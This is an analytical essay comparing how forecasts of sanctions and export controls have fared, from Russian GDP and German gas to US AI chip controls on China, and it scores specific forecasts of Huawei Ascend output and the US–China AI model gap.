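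Forecasters were also slow to learn. According to BOFIT's *Rosstat releases latest quarterly GDP figures for this year* (2022), Russian GDP fell by 5.2% in the second quarter of 2022 and grew by 0.4% in the third, so most of the damage was over by the summer. Yet in March 2023 the Bank of Finland's *BOFIT Forecast for Russia 2023–2024* (2023) predicted another fall of about 2% that year. The same month, a commentary in Fortune (2023) accused the IMF of naively repeating Putin's invented numbers because it forecast growth of 0.3%. Official growth for the year was about 4%, so the Bank of Finland's forecast was 6 points too low and the IMF's was nearly 4 points too low.

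### How much the sanctions cost Russia

Russia's GDP fell in 2022 by about a sixth as much as the IMF had forecast, but that comparison makes the sanctions look weaker than they were, because Russia would probably have grown without the war. Measured against the IMF's January forecast of 2.8% growth, the loss was 4.2 points, more than a third of the 11.3 points that its April forecast implied. The World Bank's prewar forecast of 4.3% growth would make the loss 5.7 points. Re: Russia put the loss at 5.5–6% of GDP, using an earlier and larger estimate of the fall.

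Each of these estimates includes the effects of the war as well as the sanctions, and none removes Russia's gain from high energy prices. They still come closer to answering the right question than the fall in GDP does.

GDP also includes military production, such as tanks and shells. Military-related industries led Russia's growth in 2025. The sector that builds transport equipment other than cars grew by 32% that year, while investment, including changes in inventories, fell by 3%. Kasyanchuk thinks this makes talk of widespread import substitution pointless. Solanko says that state-ordered production is little evidence of a flexible economy.

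For technology controls, the most relevant figures are for trade in the restricted goods. By late 2023, according to research that Solanko cites, world exports to Russia of the goods most needed on the battlefield were 40% below their level before the invasion, and exports of other restricted goods with military uses were down by 30%. Russia had replaced much of what it lost, but far from all of it. Its GDP still grew by 4.1% that year, so judging the controls by GDP would have made them look like a failure.

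### Germany without Russian gas

Germany got more than half of its gas from Russia when the war began. On 7 March 2022, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that losing that gas would cost between 0.5% and 3% of GDP in the first year. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemicals company BASF, said a cut-off could destroy the whole economy. The consultancy Prognos, in a study for a business association, put the loss at 12.7% of GDP, and a study for the trade union federation put it at up to 12%.

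Bachmann and colleagues first estimated the size of the shortage. Russia supplied 55% of German gas, and they assumed that other countries could replace only 5 percentage points of this within a year. Power stations could save almost 20 points by burning coal instead, which left households, services and industry about 30% short.

They then estimated what a 30% shortage would do to output. The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily firms and households can use other things instead of gas. If gas becomes 1% more expensive relative to everything else, they cut their use of gas relative to everything else by σ%. Suppose that gas normally makes up a share α of spending, that a fraction g of the normal supply remains, and that the supply of everything else is unchanged. Output as a fraction of normal is then

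[α g^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ−1)).

For Germany, α was about 1%. With σ = 0.05, the exponent on g is −19. A 20% shortage means g = 0.8, and 0.8 to the power of −19 is about 69. The bracket is therefore 0.69 + 0.99 = 1.68. Raising this to the power of −1/19 gives 0.973, so output falls by 2.7%.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output lost if gas falls 20% | Output lost if gas falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
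| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

With σ = 0, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, so a 20% shortage idles 20% of the economy. Many industry leaders pictured this, and it may be accurate for a single glass furnace. For a whole economy, even a little flexibility changes the result, because gas is such a small part of spending that buyers can afford to pay several times more for it where they really need it.

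Bachmann and colleagues chose σ = 0.1, below the 0.2 to 0.5 found in studies of households and manufacturers. With a 30% shortage, this gave a loss of 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% to allow for effects the model left out. Their more detailed model, which covered supply chains across 40 countries and 30 industries, gave a loss of only 0.2–0.3%.

The table also shows how sensitive such a calculation can be to σ. With a 30% shortage, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss from 2.3% to 11.3%, close to the estimates from industry and the unions. Nobody could have measured σ precisely enough in March 2022 to tell 0.05 from 0.1.

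A forecaster can check such estimates, however, by using the same formula to calculate the share of national spending that would go on gas after the shortage, which is α g^((σ−1)/σ) divided by the bracket. With a 30% shortage, gas would take up an implausible 90% or so of all spending if σ = 0.05, and 20%, which is already very high, if σ = 0.1. Extreme losses therefore require extreme prices, and a forecaster can reject them for that reason. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) recommends this kind of check for any forecast of a supply shock.

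### What happened in Germany

Russia cut flows through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Moll and colleagues compared July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of earlier years. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its normal consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Consumption fell by 20%, which covered the rest and let Germany put more gas into storage.

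Germany's GDP grew by 1.9% in 2022, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures don't show how much the cut-off reduced GDP, since nobody knows how much the economy would have grown with Russian gas. But for a 12% loss to be right, Germany would otherwise have had to grow by about 12%.

Gas spending rose from about 1% of national spending to about 4%. In the simple formula, that rise and a 20% fall in gas use imply a σ of about 0.14 and a loss of roughly 0.5%. The calculation is rough because the price of gas also depended on demand elsewhere and on fear of worse to come, but the implied σ is much closer to the assumption of 0.1 than to 0.

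The supply chain did not collapse either. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals dropped by close to 20%, while output in the rest of industry fell only slightly. Firms that had lost a local supplier bought the product abroad. BASF, for example, cut its German production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, and imported it from its American plants and other producers.

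A model that allowed for adaptation was therefore far more accurate than estimates that allowed for little or none, though it got the details wrong.

| Source of relief | Expected in March 2022 (points of gas consumption) | July 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra imports from other countries | 5 | 33 |
| Power stations switching fuel | almost 20 | about 0 |
| Cuts by households, services and industry | 30 | 20 |

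Bachmann and colleagues underestimated imports by a factor of more than six. They also expected power stations to save a lot of gas, but faults in French reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower kept Europe's gas plants running. The two errors partly cancelled out. The forecast was good partly because they had allowed for more hardship than Germany faced, which the headline range alone would not show.

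### Objections to the German result

Moll and Schularick helped write the 2022 forecast, so they were evaluating their own work. The economist James Hamilton, commenting on their paper, agreed that they had been right about the outcome but criticised the method. The calculation assumes that all workers and machines stay in use, which rules out a recession. After past oil shocks, much of the damage came from people cutting other spending, such as on new cars. Moll and colleagues accept that this was the biggest gap in the original analysis.

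Moll and colleagues calculated that mild weather, which many people credit for Germany's escape, accounted for less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022. They also found that the winter of 2022–23 was slightly colder than the average of the previous four. Besides the trouble in the power sector, Germany had to cope with a fire that closed a large American gas export plant for eight months. Lower Asian demand for liquefied gas helped, but it may have been a response to Europe's high prices rather than luck.

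Government policy mattered more. Germany gave households and firms a payment based on their past gas use instead of capping the price. If the market price was 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household still saved 25 cents for each one it didn't use. Tarek Hassan, who also commented on the paper, points out that a forecast based on substitution holds only if the government lets people face the higher price. Forecasters of the US–China AI gap therefore have to consider whether Beijing will let scarce chips go to the labs that can make the most use of them.

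### Who supplied the forecasts

Before the cut-off, German ministers took advice mainly from companies that relied on Russian gas and so had an interest in making a break with Russia look impossible. In July 2022, a few months after its chief executive, Martin Brudermüller, had warned of economic ruin, BASF told financial analysts that its main site could keep running on half its maximum gas demand.

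Hassan suggests reading what companies tell their investors, because companies have a lot to lose by misleading them. He found that at the height of the crisis, gas supply made up only 2.2% of the risks German companies discussed on calls with investors, while inflation made up 7.7%. Analysts could read Chinese technology companies' statements the same way, including Alibaba's forecast that its cloud growth will recover by 2028.

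The high estimates also affected policy. Jörg Kukies, an adviser to the German chancellor, argued that nobody could know whether the cost would be 2% or 10% of GDP, and the government kept buying Russian gas until Russia stopped selling it. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have stopped buying on 1 April 2022 and still ended the winter with its storage 25% full, instead of the actual 65%, even without further gas savings. If they are right, the forecasts that ignored substitution deterred Germany from an embargo it could have withstood.

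### When the target was a technology

Export controls on AI chips target one technology, not a whole economy. The closest precedents are harder to score, because people at the time mostly argued about whether such controls would work and seldom published numerical forecasts.

Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc from around 1950 until the end of the Cold War, through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union responded by smuggling and copying. It decided in the late 1960s to build machines compatible with IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964, and its first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Copying saved design work, but it tied Soviet engineers to a model that was already old, and they had to start again whenever IBM replaced it. The Soviet lag behind the West persisted, and grew in some areas once Western firms began to mass-produce microprocessors.

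A forecaster who expected Soviet adaptation to close the computing gap would have been badly wrong, but the controls were only one cause of the lag. Soviet factories also had little competition and poor quality control, and their customers could not easily reject a bad computer. China's technology companies, by contrast, compete fiercely and sell worldwide. The Soviet case shows that a large, determined state can fail to catch up, but not how much the controls contributed to that failure.

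Japan imposed narrower controls in July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea. It began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and screens: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Japanese firms dominated the supply of all three, and many commentators feared that Korean chip factories would have to stop. The factories kept running, partly because Japan approved shipments. Korean firms soon replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride, an etching chemical, with domestic and other supplies. The most advanced photoresists, which are much harder to make, still came largely from Japanese companies. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

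Korea's experience suggests that firms facing export controls start by replacing the easiest products. Korean firms replaced hydrogen fluoride quickly, but an analyst who expected them to replace photoresist as fast would have been too optimistic. Likewise, progress in Chinese AI chips may not mean that China will soon make advanced lithography machines.

American satellite rules show how firms in a third country can adapt to export controls. In 1999, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, mainly because it feared that American companies were helping China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer then began to sell satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. American manufacturers lost market share, although a telecoms slump makes it hard to say how much of the loss the rules caused. The United States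 removed most commercial satellites from the weapons list in 2014. A model that included only the United States and China would leave out the most important response, which came from a competitor in an allied country.

### Which way the errors run

In Russia and Germany, forecasters mostly overestimated the harm of a cut-off because they underestimated how people would respond. Lost imports are easy to count on the day of a cut-off, but the responses are spread over thousands of firms that have not yet thought of them.

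Iranian oil is a partial exception. When the United States announced in May 2018 that it would reimpose sanctions, Europe, China and India opposed them, and many traders expected a limited effect. But foreign buyers feared losing access to the American financial system, and Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to under 500,000 by late 2019. The traders had underestimated how far companies would comply with sanctions their own governments opposed. By 2024, exports were back to about 1.5 million barrels a day, nearly all going to China. A forecast that underestimated the sanctions' effect in the first two years could have looked about right, or even too high, by 2024.

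The effect of a sanction can change greatly over time. Economists expect elasticities to rise as people have longer to adjust. German glassmakers couldn't switch their furnaces from gas to oil overnight, but some did so within months. In Russia, the gap between the IMF's April 2022 forecast and the actual size of the economy widened from 7% of 2021 GDP in 2022 to 13% in 2023, because the IMF expected the economy to keep shrinking but government spending made it grow.

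Errors shrink when forecasters update their forecasts. The IMF's error for 2022 fell from 7.1 percentage points in April to 2 points in October. The World Bank's later forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, but luck probably helped, since the same report underestimated growth in 2024 by 2.7 points. An unrevised forecast becomes less reliable every year, and policymakers tend to remember the first forecast.

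How much to reduce an estimate of the damage from sanctions depends on what the target has lost and how many others can supply it. It would therefore be a mistake to cut every estimate of the damage chip controls do to China by the roughly two thirds suggested by the Russian figures.

### From gas to chips

The German result depended on gas being about 1% of spending. Computing power is a far larger share of an AI lab's costs. Suppose it is half of those costs, and a lab loses 30% of its computing power. The same formula then gives the following losses.

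| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gas, 1% of spending | Computing power, 50% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 16% |

A little substitution reduces the loss by more than nine tenths for gas, but even very easy substitution only halves it for computing power. A Chinese AI lab is more like a German fertiliser plant than the German economy as a whole, and fertiliser was one of the industries where output fell sharply. Converting the lab's lost output into a lag in months also requires knowing how fast the frontier moves.

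The countries in these earlier cases also had more alternative suppliers or buyers than China has for the best AI chips. Europe could get gas from Norway, the United States and Algeria, and high prices drew more of it there. Russia found buyers for its oil in countries outside the sanctions. Korean firms could replace hydrogen fluoride quickly because other chemical makers already knew how to produce it. For the best AI chips, one Taiwanese company does most of the manufacturing, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and their governments have joined at least some of the controls. No large neutral supplier can do for China what Turkey did for Russia.

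China also has to keep improving its chips to catch up, whereas a German household that turned down its heating in 2022 did not need to turn it down further each year to stay level with its neighbours. A Chinese chipmaker that matches last year's Nvidia chip is still behind, because Nvidia has since released a better one. Soviet copies of IBM's machines fell behind in the same way.

Some of the German experience does apply to China. When Germany imported ammonia instead of making it, it was importing gas in another form. Chinese labs likewise import American computing power in another form when they distil an American model or rent a data centre in Malaysia. Bachmann and colleagues missed most of the extra gas imports even though they were looking for them, so analysts who list the ways Chinese labs might get round the November rule on overseas data centres have probably missed some too.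 The companies that told Berlin they could not do without Russian gas had a financial interest in the decision, and so do some of the people who say that a control will fail or cause ruin, because they sell the restricted product.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

Only the Russian and German cases include forecasts precise enough to score, and both come from the same war. The table lists eight forecasts for Russia, but the forecasters read each other's work, made the same assumptions about Moscow's policy and were all surprised by the same events, so their errors are closer to one independent observation than eight.

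Researchers also choose cases after the outcomes are known, and they write more about forecasts that failed badly than about sanctions that did roughly what people expected. This probably makes forecast errors look larger and more one-sided than they are. To get a fair sample, researchers would need to list every major sanction or export control of the past few decades, find the forecasts made at the time, and score them all.

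The sanctions changed after the forecasts were made. The IMF's April forecast for Russia assumed that further sanctions would spare the energy sector. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, warned that sanctions on energy could cut Russia's output by as much as 17% by 2023 (Euronews, 2022). In December 2022, the EU banned seaborne imports of Russian crude oil and the G7 countries capped its price at $60 a barrel, but Western governments left Russian gas exports alone. These measures only partly matched the sanctions Gourinchas described, and they came ten months into the war, after Russia had earned record export revenues and had time to prepare. His warning looks far too pessimistic, but the size of the error can't be measured because the policy he described never fully took effect.

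Most forecasts about chip controls will also be hard to check against outcomes. If a forecaster says that strict enforcement will produce a twelvefold compute gap, but Washington enforces the rules for eight months and then grants exemptions, the result will not show whether the forecast was right. This is another reason for forecasters to state the rules they assume. They should also state the response they expect from China.

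## How forecasts about Chinese chips and AI have fared

Public forecasts about Chinese chips and AI go back only a few years, and most were remarks without a probability. A dozen were specific enough to check against what happened, though some have not yet come due.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are close. SemiAnalysis puts it at 805,000 Ascend chips and Epoch AI at 800,000. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. For AI models, the measures are Epoch AI's index and CAISI's tests.

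Several of the forecasts come from press reports. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) covered testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported an estimate by Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities. Shao (2024), in *A trip to Shanghai's AI mega-conference*, reported a remark by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) covered a Beijing conference where researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese start-ups gave odds.

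Lennart Heim, an AI chip analyst, published his forecasts in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The pseudonymous essayist Gwern set out a deliberately pessimistic case in *The State of Chinese AI*. The annual State of AI Report ends with predictions and grades them in its next edition. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025.

| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
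|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo | No evidence that SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips at scale | Capacity of 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | Out of date within about two years |
| Early 2024, Joe Tsai (Shao) | China is at least two years behind | A Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release (Epoch AI) | Too pessimistic on this measure |
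| 2024, State of AI Report | Within a year, an open model will beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests | DeepSeek-R1 did so in January 2025 (State of AI Report) | Right |
| November 2024, Gwern | China keeps trailing by about six months and produces no exciting models | Average lag of seven months (Epoch AI), but R1 was widely imitated | Right about the lag, wrong about the models |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 | About 13%, inferred from Rhodium Group's ratio | About right |
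| April 2025, Lennart Heim (RAND) | China will probably match American models in 2025 | Best Chinese score 145, best American score 154 (Epoch AI) | Wrong |
| May 2025, Vijay Rakesh (TechNode) | Huawei ships 700,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 812,000 (The Decoder) | 14% too low |
| June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler (Bloomberg Law) | Huawei can make only 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 812,000 (The Decoder) | Too low by a factor of four |
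| July 2025, Blablová and Rahman | China stays at least one hardware generation behind, unless controls erode or China makes record progress | Huawei's best 2026 chip has half the power of an H100, which is two generations old (Epoch AI) | Right so far |
| September 2025, SemiAnalysis | Without more foreign memory, Huawei makes fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 | Median estimate of 1.5 million (Epoch AI) | Probably too low, but the year isn't over |
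| 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | Even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 | Under 4% (Epoch AI) | Right so far |
| January 2026, Chinese researchers (eWeek) | Less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company overtakes the American leaders in three to five years | Due 2029–2031 | Not yet due |

Other forecasts are not yet due. For example, Elon Musk predicted that Chinese models will reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in the first quarter of 2027, scaling01 gave dates for the same event, and Ahmed warned of a lag of up to nine months.

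### Where forecasters missed China's response

The October 2022 US rules restricted China's access to equipment for making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, and many people expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to stall there. TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that July. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, and the debate shifted to how many such chips SMIC could make. A few weeks later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the US had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Her remark described the evidence at the time, but officials used it to reassure Congress about what would follow.

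SMIC had reached this class of process with older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times. SemiAnalysis points out that one suitable ASML model could still be shipped to China, even to some SMIC sites. SMIC now makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR on a newer process of the same class, and Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

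The sceptics were closer to the truth about large AI processors than about phone chips, and their doubts that SMIC could make AI chips in volume held up for roughly two years. Rakesh estimated in May 2025 that only about 30% of SMIC's Ascend 910Cs worked. In 2024 and 2025 Huawei relied largely on its illegally obtained TSMC dies, which SemiAnalysis counts at 2.9 million.

Those TSMC dies also explain much of Kessler's error. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Six weeks earlier, Heim had written that Huawei held about 3 million TSMC dies. A 910C uses two, so that stock alone could supply up to 1.5 million chips. Huawei had stockpiled memory too. SemiAnalysis calculates that Samsung shipped China 7 million stacks of HBM in the month between the announcement of the December 2024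 controls and the compliance date.

Kessler may have meant only what China could make without those stocks. His figure also matches the 200,000 Ascends that Huawei reportedly made in 2024, though SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei made 507,000 that year. Either way, the figure was far too low for lawmakers who wanted to know how many chips Chinese labs would get. Kessler gave it as an upper limit, which should rarely be exceeded, but the outcome was four times as high.

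SemiAnalysis, which had called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark", then seems to have failed to anticipate a Chinese response itself. It forecast that Chinese factories would make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. It considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei apparently built the 950PR around such memory, for the stage in which a model processes its prompt, where memory speed matters less.

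Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be 750,000 chips, below SemiAnalysis's ceiling of 1 million. About 240,000 of those chips use Chinese HBM, very close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI bases its memory projections partly on SemiAnalysis's figures. But it suggests that SemiAnalysis understood the memory bottleneck well and went wrong by assuming that Huawei would keep designing chips limited by it.

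Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 surprised forecasters in the opposite direction. In May, American officials approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for clearance from their own government, according to the news site Forkast. At a House hearing on 14 July, the US government confirmed for the first time that any H200s were shipping, Legis1 reports. Such late confirmation makes the 3 million sales in the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario for 2026 look out of reach.

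Chinese labs also upset forecasts about open models, which anyone can download. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that such models would fade as leading labs kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades this as the series' one clearly wrong prediction. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open models (its two examples are both Chinese) perform on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

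### Rules that changed or leaked

Some forecasts assumed that export controls would be as strict in practice as they were on paper. Besides Nvidia's redesigned chips, Heim lists other ways the controls fell short. Chinese companies on the Entity List built physical bridges to unlisted plants that could still buy advanced equipment. News of the December 2024 memory controls leaked in July, which gave buyers five months to stock up. A forecaster who wrongly predicted in 2022 that strict controls would hold China back may still have been right about what strict controls would have done.

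Blablová and Rahman qualified their hardware forecast with the words "unless export controls erode". Since then the US government has licensed some H20s and then H200s in exchange for a share of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could be seen as contradicting the past US practice of not negotiating over such controls. People can disagree about whether the controls have eroded in the sense Blablová and Rahman meant. Nobody has had to settle the question, because the chips China makes are still more than a generation behind, but if Huawei had caught up, both the forecasters and their critics could have claimed to be right.

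### Where the American frontier moved

Heim was roughly right about how far Chinese models would climb, and his forecast would have done much better if American models hadn't improved too. When he wrote in April 2025, the best American score on Epoch AI's index was 146.8, by OpenAI's o3, and the best Chinese score was about 139. By late July a Chinese model had come within 1.5 points of o3, at 145.3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August at 150, Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November at 154, and the best Chinese score barely rose for the rest of the year. The lead that remained came from American progress. CAISI reached a similar conclusion in its tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when it came out that November.

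*AI 2027* made the opposite error, forecasting faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that overall progress had run at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. It also found that compute had grown mostly on schedule, though probably no lab had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5. Forecasting the gap also requires forecasting the leader's progress, which forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated.

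### Measures that allowed two answers

Tsai's "two years" looks too pessimistic when measured between release dates. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and a Chinese model passed it in May 2024, 21 months later. If Tsai was counting from when American labs first had the capability in-house, he was nearly right. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu (now Z.AI) warned that the gap might be widening, because American companies have models that they have not released.

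Even after Moonshot released Kimi K3, observers disagreed widely about how close it was to the frontier. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. *On Kimi K3* put the model at least four months behind, and probably six. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published and Fable 5 on 12, so each side had results to cite.

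Huawei's 2025 chip output is also much less certain than the agreement on 800,000 chips suggests. Shortly after SemiAnalysis published its forecast, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei would produce up to 1 million dies in 2025. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips would take almost 1.5 million dies, because 653,000 of them are the two-die 910C. At 0.38 H100-equivalents per die, Gulf News' figure gives up to about 380,000 H100-equivalents and SemiAnalysis's gives about 550,000.

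Growth forecasts are subject to the same uncertainty. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million advanced AI chips in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* reports that IDC counted 1.65 million cards for 2025. IDC's count is presumably higher because it includes weaker chips. Measured against that count, shipments of 2.12 million would be growth of only about 28%.

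### What the better forecasts got right

Rakesh made the closest forecast of Huawei's 2025 output, publishing a figure of 700,000 chips in May. The Council on Foreign Relations later described 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, although Rakesh's figure was already public. That assumption proved correct, but the Council's conclusion still held because Nvidia produces so much more computing power that even a large error about Huawei hardly changes the ratio between them.

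Unusually, Gwern's essay set out what readers should check and when. The six-month test was where the research everyone was imitating came from. DeepSeek-R1 had appeared by then, which counts against the essay, though R1 followed OpenAI's o1. The twelve-month test was whether the world's best AI data centre was in China, and it was not. The eighteen-month test was whether people used a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better. In spring 2026, CAISI judged the best Chinese model it had tested to be about eight months behind. Gwern called the essay's view an extreme case and did not hold it strongly, but it was more accurate than many confident predictions that China was about to take the lead.

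*AI 2027* expected China's share of world computing power to stay at about 12%. Rhodium Group's ratio of 6 for 2026 implies about 13%, if the United States still has the 77% share that Heim reported in 2025. Like Gwern's six-month lag, this was a forecast of little change. Such forecasts have done well so far, which is some evidence for simple extrapolation. But the sample is small and was chosen after the fact from forecasts that people remembered, and every forecast in it covers a period in which Chinese firms could still rent American chips abroad.

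### Why a missed forecast doesn't show that a policy failed

As with Russia's GDP under sanctions, the error in a forecast is not the same as the effect of the policy. Kessler's estimate shows how much the two can differ.

Kessler's forecast error doesn't measure how much the controls reduced Huawei's output. Kessler, the official responsible for the controls, underestimated 2025 output by about 600,000 chips, or a factor of four. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends that year, instead of 805,000, if it had had enough memory. SemiAnalysis attributes the memory shortage to the controls, which on this estimate cut output by about 370,000 chips, or nearly a third. For 2026, SemiAnalysis put output without the shortage at over 5 million, against the 1.5 million that Epoch AI now expects. SemiAnalysis favours stricter controls, and its estimates assume that SMIC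 would have used all its spare capacity to make Ascends, so the true effect may be smaller.

The same goes for forecasts of models. Heim expected China to catch up in 2025 and still supported the controls. He argued that a country short of chips can devote enough of them to one flagship model, but will struggle to run many experiments or serve many users. His case for the controls allowed for China catching up, so the failure of his forecast doesn't confirm that case.

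### Odds that depend on a decision

Prediction markets and expert surveys can forecast what will happen if a policy is adopted and if it isn't, but the difference between the two forecasts doesn't measure the policy's effect. Washington tends to tighten restrictions when China looks close to catching up, which distorts these forecasts just as it distorts the record of past gaps.

Suppose Chinese AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody in the market knows which. The question is whether the US–China AI gap will be under six months at the end of 2028. Tighter controls reduce the chance of that by 20 percentage points in either case. Washington will learn more before it decides whether to tighten controls, and it usually tightens them when China looks strong.

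| | China strong | China weak | Odds in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Washington tightens | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of a gap under six months if it tightens | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a gap under six months if it doesn't | 80% | 30% | 40% |

If Washington tightens controls, there is an 80% chance that China was strong, so the chance of a small gap is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. If Washington leaves the controls unchanged, there is an 80% chance that China was weak, so the chance of a small gap is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. Even with perfectly rational traders, market prices make tighter controls appear to raise the chance of a small gap by 10 points, when they lower it by 20 points whether China was strong or weak.

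The bias can also run the other way, because a government that revokes the H200 licences will probably pursue smugglers as well. If a prediction market on what happens after revocation is used to estimate the effect of revocation, the estimate would include part of the effect of the policing.

This problem has partial remedies. If Washington decided by coin toss, the market would give 35% with tighter controls and 55% without, and the difference would be the true effect. No government will set chip policy that way, but traders could bet on what happens if a court strikes down a rule on a technicality, which has little to do with how strong China is. They could also bet on narrower cases, such as what happens with and without tightening when the measured gap is four months. This works to the extent that the measured gap captures what Washington is reacting to. Researchers can put the causal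 question directly to experts, though not to markets, by asking what the gap would be if Washington tightened the rules tomorrow for no new reason.

### What a scorable policy forecast would contain

The State of AI Report is a good model for ordinary forecasts. Each edition makes about ten predictions that can be proved wrong within twelve months. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. One prediction the report counts as a hit shows why a forecast has to specify its scope. It said that rivals would not weaken Nvidia's position, which was right worldwide, but Nvidia's share in China fell from about 90% before the export controls to 55% in 2025.

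A forecast meant to inform policy needs more than that:

- **A quantity that someone will publish.** "Finished Ascend chips shipped in 2027, by IDC's count" can be scored. "Huawei's capacity" cannot, because it might or might not include chips built from stockpiled parts.
- **The rules, and how strictly officials enforce them.** The forecaster should say what would void the forecast, such as licences for more than a stated number of chips.
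- **A number for each policy.** Both numbers should rest on the same information and the same date, and answer the causal question.
- **The expected Chinese response.** If Kessler had published separate figures for SMIC's dies, TSMC's dies and stockpiled memory, readers could have seen which one was wrong, and perhaps corrected it in time.
- **Probabilities.** A hit rate of 48% is excellent for long shots and poor for safe bets. And if no Chinese company takes the lead by 2031, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it 19% will both appear to have been right.
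- **Grounds for changing the verdict.** The scorecard for *Situational Awareness* lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its grades.

Here is an example of such a forecast, with invented numbers. If the November rule stays in force through 2027 and the Bureau licenses less than 100,000 H100-equivalents of overseas computing for Chinese firms, there is an 80% chance that the best Chinese model will be 7 to 12 months behind at the end of the year and Huawei will ship 1.5 to 2.5 million Ascends. If Washington repeals the rule by April, the range for the gap is 4 to 9 months, and the range for Huawei's shipments is the same.

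At most one of the two forecasts can be scored, because Washington will either keep the rule or repeal it. Policymakers want to know the difference between the two outcomes, which can never be observed directly. Readers can still check whether the same forecaster, using the same method, is usually right about whichever policy Washington picks. The rules have changed often enough that a forecaster who had published such pairs since October 2022 would now have six scored results.
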